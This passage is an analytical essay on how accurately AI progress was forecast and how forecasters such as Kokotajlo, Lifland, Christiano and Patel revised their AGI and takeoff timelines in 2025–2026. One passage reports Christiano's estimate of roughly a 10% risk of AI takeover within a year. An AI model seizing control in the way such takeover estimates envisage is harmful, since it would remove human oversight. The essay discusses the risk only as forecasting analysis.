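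The single figure covers very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with the predicted $18 billion, while scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, short of the predicted 85%. AI's contribution to software research was also behind the forecast, but mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. The 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's model, and 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the team's published graph, which contained an error.

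A pace below 1 was also what the team should have expected, since its median dates were later than the scenario's.

### Forecasts made since late 2025

Cotra made one of the clearest forecasts about 2026. On 14 January, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Cotra explained a month later in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40 hours.

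In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra called the forecast "much too conservative". Half of the doublings expected for the year had happened in a few weeks. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. Cotra doubted that the measure would still be meaningful at that length, because people usually split months-long projects into parts that different workers can do. An AI that could reliably do each part might manage a project of almost any size.

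By November, the best models could do about 40 hours of work on METR's new tasks, which is 0.7 doublings above Cotra's first median and 1.3 below the revised one. On this rough measure, Cotra was right that the original forecast was too low, but the revised forecast missed by more because Cotra had raised it too far in response to a single noisy result from a nearly saturated test.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a late-2025 survey about LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted that the best score on its hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, solving five of the 15 problems. A reader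 noted that earlier models had together already solved three of the 15, so the advance was smaller than it looks from the percentages.

The panel also expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach between three and four hours by the end of 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey had ended, on 8 May.

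Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems show how much can depend on the wording of a question. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving one of the problems, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. They made these forecasts in August and September 2025, and OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about a year later. Yet the 2027 question will probably resolve as "no", because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prize, waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution.

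In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that this rule led him to put the chance at 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030. The 2% will probably earn him a good score, but it is more a forecast about a committee's timetable than about AI. Some of the experts' low numbers may also reflect the rule rather than a low opinion of AI.

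### Do the errors run one way?

Errors in scores are hard to compare across benchmarks, but errors in time are easier to compare:

| Milestone | Forecast date | Actual date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the MATH problems | mid-2025 | June 2022 | 3 years too late |
| A third of LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems | end of 2030 | about the start of 2026 | 5 years too late |
| 80% time horizon of three hours | end of 2026 | May 2026 | 7 months too late |
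| Riemann hypothesis | 2035 | November 2026 | about 9 years too late |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 | 4 months too early |

The date for the Riemann hypothesis is from a comment by Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, which says that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. The table can include only milestones that have already happened, so it makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they were. For example, it leaves out anything that was predicted for 2025 and still hasn't happened, because there is no actual date to put in the third column.

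Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, collected many notable public predictions about 2025 and found that they mostly overestimated AI. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Problem that year, which was too early by about nine months. Taylor warned that people who make bold short-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most from AI.

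Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached the opposite conclusion about the 18 months to October 2026. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders promise in six months takes six to 18 months.

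The two findings are compatible, because Taylor looked at people who had chosen to make striking claims, while Todd also included people who had answered surveys. An example from mathematics fits both findings. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said his company was close to solving a Millennium Problem, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. In June the president of the Clay Institute said AI was very far from contributing anything serious. OpenAI solved one of the problems 20 months after the first statement and 15 months after the second. The head of Google DeepMind was slightly early and had the wrong company, but he was much closer than the president of the Clay Institute.

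The errors also depended on what was being forecast. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, commissioned an AI forecasting tournament on Metaculus in 2019, and by June 2023 the answers to 69 of its 111 questions were clear. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, slightly, economic measures such as technology companies' share prices. Across all the questions, they showed no bias in either direction. Some of these measures are not very relevant to AI progress. For example, the computing questions included a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the answers also predate the effects of ChatGPT.

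That tournament suggested that AI improves faster on tests than people expect but affects the world more slowly. The 2025 survey supports this for public concern, which forecasters overestimated about threefold. Revenue is a large exception, because customers were paying for AI much sooner than even a bullish group had expected. The robust version of CIFAR-10, which tests whether a system still works when someone tries to fool it, is a smaller exception, because progress on it was slower than forecast.

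Forecasts of benchmark scores and mathematics were mostly too low, but that pattern doesn't hold for everything. The errors also weren't all independent, because reasoning models raised scores in many fields at once from late 2024, and almost any forecast that didn't anticipate them would have been too low. Someone who now adds a few years' worth of progress to every forecast to correct for past pessimism is assuming there will be another surprise of that size.

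### From benchmarks to takeoff

A forecaster can predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about takeoff. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a median forecast for AGI of around 2031, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, has argued that it is several decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, so both could expect the same scores. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo all workers by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later.

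In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. Their short-term accuracy is therefore little help in choosing between their long-term views.

A result is evidence about takeoff only if one view of takeoff made it more likely than another did. Christiano's numbers for the olympiad bet can illustrate this. If he thought gold had an 8% chance overall, and winning it would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, then Bayes' rule gives:

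chance of gold if takeoff will be hard = 0.5 × 0.08 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 13%

chance of gold otherwise = 0.5 × 0.08 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 6%

Christiano therefore thought gold was a little over twice as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff than in one that wasn't. Someone who thought it equally likely in both worlds should have changed their date for powerful AI, perhaps by a lot, but kept the same probability of a hard takeoff. Most one-year benchmark results are probably closer to being equally likely in both worlds, because people with opposite views of takeoff can extend the same trend and make similar forecasts.

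The forecasts also cover the period before AI does most of the AI research, so their accuracy doesn't show how fast takeoff will be. At 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, its one-year takeoff would last about 18 months, but only if the feedback from AI research is weaker in the same proportion. Nothing that happened in 2025 tested that, and Lifland and Kokotajlo's grades for that year would be the same whether the takeoff lasts six months or ten years.

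Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into this problem when choosing a bet. They looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world. Christiano offered to bet that the economy would grow fast for several years before then. But he admitted the terms were unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

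## How have forecasters revised their expectations of takeoff?

Forecasters can change their minds about when takeoff will begin, how long it will last, or both. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts the two separately and explains its revisions, so its record is the easiest to follow.

### Later, then sooner

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts had moved a long way before the scenario came out. In 2018 his median date for AGI, the date by which he gave it an even chance of arriving, was about 2070. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, it fell to about 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 in late 2022. Eli Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021 and fell to 2050 the next summer, after scores on MATH and MMLU had risen much faster than Lifland expected. By AGI, both mean AI at least as good as the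 top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Their medians since then are:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | models based on benchmarks and time horizons |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | progress without big jumps; corrections to the model |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | events slower than the scenario; early results from a new model |
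| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | the finished model, with adjustments |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | faster progress in coding |

Several newspapers overstated the delay by comparing 2027, which had been the team's most likely year, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026.

Some of that delay was a response to AI progress in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have brought the 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was well short of that. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the 185 days in 2024, but there had been no very large jump. Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt.

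Most of the delay in the group's model, however, came from corrections to the model itself. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) compares the old and new versions using Lifland's settings. The predicted date for fully automated, superhuman coding moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that early AI would speed up research less. The old version had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug that exaggerated the speed-up. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and counting the computing power needed for experiments added another. Only about 0.6 years came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected.

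Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded from new METR measurements that the time horizon was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had previously assumed.

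Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

### Extrapolating the speed-up

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to date the Automated Coder. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

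months to go = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. On those figures, the required uplift would be reached in 21 months, in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time nearer 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. But if the present uplift were only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study of programmers, the date would be May 2029.

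With the full model, all three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is fairly weak evidence, because he had guessed the inputs to all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

The three authors still disagreed a good deal. Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070. Their new forecasts explicitly assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Their earlier forecasts were vague about this, so the old and new dates are not perfectly comparable.

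### A surprise for the model

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. A company with a SAR would rather use only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AGI would arrive before 2028.

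In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a SAR before 2029 at 50%. Lifland's forecast changed more. Lifland's median for an Automated Coder, which is easier to build than a SAR, had been January 2030, so the SAR date moved by at least two years in under three months.

The team calculated from METR's findings that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In *AI 2027*, the speed-up reaches that level five months later. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the team's own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

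To get new dates, the team extended several trends and then adjusted the full model:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff, growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Growing research speed-up from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
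| A simple model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Full model, filtered to match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Research taste means skill at choosing research directions and experiments, and at learning from the results. The first three methods leave out further speed-up from automation, so their estimates could be too cautious. But the second relies on staff reports of their own productivity, which staff may exaggerate. Davidson's model assumes that better software alone can keep progress accelerating, which is one of the main points in dispute.

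The full model runs many simulations, each with different values for unknown quantities, such as how fast AI's research taste improves. For the filtered model, the team kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and half of those reached a SAR by February 2027. In the typical simulation they kept, AI had already matched the median human researcher's taste by September 2026, so it needed less improvement to reach a SAR. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates became later, because in most of the simulations kept by the first filter, the speed-up had grown faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

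This is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model is sound and the measurement is accurate, but neither is certain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall acceleration were only 1.3, in which case the filter kept the wrong simulations. Someone who had thought a speed-up of 1.7 very unlikely, and knew the measurement was rough, would normally estimate that the true value was somewhat below 1.7.

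A model that assigns a probability of less than 4% to what seems to have happened may also have the wrong structure, and filtering cannot fix that. The team looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusions. The methods also draw heavily on evidence from one company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks.

### Did they expect a faster takeoff too?

Until November, the changes in dates were a poor guide to changes in takeoff speed:

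| Revision | Arrival of automated coding | Takeoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3 to 5 years later | slower |
| April 2026 | about 1½ years earlier | almost unchanged |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | somewhat slower |

The December 2025 revision mainly changed the estimate of how quickly each improvement leads to the next. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 70% as long as the one before. If better research taste were the only source of progress, each doubling in the new model's median case would take 20% longer than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months under the old assumption and 45 under the new one.

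More computing power and better coding would reduce the second figure. In the new model, there was still a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median. Lifland thought the model's takeoff was too slow, and raised the chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within three years from 43% to 60%, partly because AI could also speed up chipmaking and the rest of the economy.

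In April 2026 the medians for automated coding and AGI both moved about a year and a half earlier, so the time between them stayed roughly the same. In August the team began to allow for the time companies need to retrain models before they can benefit from better algorithms. This change made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower, even though its expected start moved closer.

The November forecast implies a faster takeoff as well as an earlier one. In January, Lifland's medians for an Automated Coder and AGI were about three years apart. If AGI now has at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, the gap between the two must be only months in many of the futures Lifland considers likely.

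Some of this may reflect how the model works. In the December version, simulations with early dates tended to have fast takeoffs too. Doublings shortened at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those that reached superhuman coding in 2027. Evidence for an early date therefore automatically makes a fast takeoff more likely in the model. Kokotajlo had doubted this link because a later takeoff could use much more computing power, which might make it extremely fast.

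### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano had long argued that takeoff would be gradual. In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. In early 2022 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 25%.

Christiano's timelines are now far shorter. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, published on 16 November 2026, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies moved at full speed. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is more exact than the estimate he gave.

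Christiano's main reason is that AI development is increasingly automated, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of labour going into it. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that this is close to the world Christiano might have described in 2016, apart from the timing.

That seems largely right, because Christiano's views on takeoff speed may have changed much less than the dates he expects. He already gave a hard takeoff a 30% chance in 2022, before he lost the olympiad bet. His newer one-in-three chance of imminent superintelligence is an estimate of something different. His 2018 test of a slow takeoff requires world output to double over four years, and superintelligence in 2027 would leave little time for that. But output could still pass the test if new factories and power stations then took years to build.

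### From mathematics to AI research

Patel changed his mind more abruptly. In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he called continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience, a "huge bottleneck". Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted superintelligence by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible.

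Patel's argument starts from the speed of progress in mathematics. AI solved a Millennium Problem, but the philosopher Toby Ord objected that there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, because AI companies mainly want training methods that work, whether or not anyone can explain why, while mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs. An AI that keeps trying and combining known ideas could be more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians.

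Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did. Many researchers already knew about its central mechanism, attention, which lets a network weigh how relevant each part of a text is to the others. If other good combinations of known ideas remain undiscovered, AI systems that have wide knowledge and can keep searching for a long time should find them.

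The comparison is persuasive about the kind of thinking involved, but less so about the cost of checking it, because thousands of failed training runs on large models would be very expensive, while failed proofs cost little to reject. Patel's argument is therefore strongest where small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones.

Patel also cites evidence from inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Among OpenAI's researchers, the top 10% of AI users increased their coding-agent use from about $1,000 a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures show that researchers are handing over much more work to AI, but they don't measure how much faster the research is going.

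Patel has kept much of his earlier view. In his reply to critics, he still held that missing learning abilities make models less productive, and that a system like GPT-6 could not automate all white-collar work. But he now thinks AI can automate AI research before it has those abilities, and that the resulting progress can supply them.

### Surveys and prediction platforms

The broader surveys give later dates, but they are also older. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. These dates are hard to reconcile, since an occupation consists of tasks. The answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability. These inconsistencies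 strongly suggest that experts had no settled view in 2023, so the survey is poor evidence for any particular date.

In December 2025, a combined estimate from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. That was close to Kokotajlo's median at the time and about five years earlier than Lifland's. The estimate predates METR's findings and the mathematical results of 2026, so it doesn't show how forecasters on these platforms responded to them. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel has made more recent forecasts about time horizons, programming and mathematics, but these cover steps on the way to takeoff rather than how long takeoff would last.

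Some older models now also give earlier dates, without changes to their basic structure. Davidson's 2023 model originally predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed, and with the newer data the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Such revisions are less suspect because the equations were fixed before the data arrived.

### Those who moved less

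In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the November revisions were right in direction but sometimes too large. He put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said that without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility. Small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can move the date a long way, so he advised people to plan for both outcomes.

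Ege Erdil also expects a slower path. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that this was not a huge difference, and it would not take much evidence to narrow it. A 20% probability means odds of one to four, so a single finding four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't would raise Erdil's probability to 50%.

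In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) describes a broader position he calls responsible scepticism. People who hold it accept that AI is improving rapidly and that nothing in principle prevents machines from matching human abilities. But they doubt that self-improvement, superintelligence and the transformation of society will all come as fast, or go as far, as predicted. One reason is that the largest and fastest change in history is unlikely to happen in any given few years, so predicting that it will requires strong evidence.

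Strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability, however. If someone gives a fast takeoff a 1% chance and then sees evidence 20 times as likely under a fast takeoff as otherwise, the probability rises to about 17%. Williams grants that none of the sceptical arguments is decisive. He thinks the best of them challenge the speed and scale of the predictions but not their direction. He wants collective decisions to give heavy weight to the possibility that the sceptics are wrong.

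### New evidence or the latest data point?

If a forecaster makes full use of the evidence, the direction of their next revision should be unpredictable, because the current forecast should already reflect any evidence that would predict it. Kokotajlo did not meet this standard in December 2025, when he wrote that he had private information pointing towards shorter timelines and expected his next update to go that way, which it did. His median had also moved earlier four times in a row between 2018 and 2022. If earlier and later revisions were equally likely, that would happen by chance one time in 16. Both episodes suggest that he reacted too slowly to the evidence.

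Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about the revisions of November 2026. He says many people were making up for having failed to update earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months. He also asks whether these forecasters' views really depend so much on the exact points on one graph.

Some forecasters also show signs of overreacting. Eight days after METR's report, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggested a median of early 2028 for superintelligence, relying heavily on the report. Yet Jurkovic had helped develop the argument that persuaded Kokotajlo to lengthen his timelines in February 2025. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) described himself as "shortening my timelines again". Forecasts that swing by years within months have probably been too confident at some point, though changing direction is not in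 itself a mistake.

A revision is easier to trust when the forecaster states which expectation failed, by how much, and why it mattered. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the writer had expected the 50% time horizon to be about four times as long on easy-to-check programming tasks as on METR's tasks, but found that it was about 20 times as long, and then revised towards faster progress in 2026.

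The AI Futures Project's largest reversal has a similar explanation. Its biggest correction in December 2025 was to assume that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. METR's findings contradict that assumption more directly than they contradict any other part of the model. The team therefore had a good reason to change its dates in November, but one rough measurement at one company seems too little to justify moving Lifland's by more than two years.

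There is even less evidence for a change in takeoff speed. In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected to learn little about speed from events in the coming year, and thought disagreements over how to model takeoff mattered more than better estimates of the model's parameters. METR's report was more informative than he expected, but it measured a speed-up while people were still doing much of the research. Forecasts of what happens once people no longer do so still depend mostly on the choice of model.
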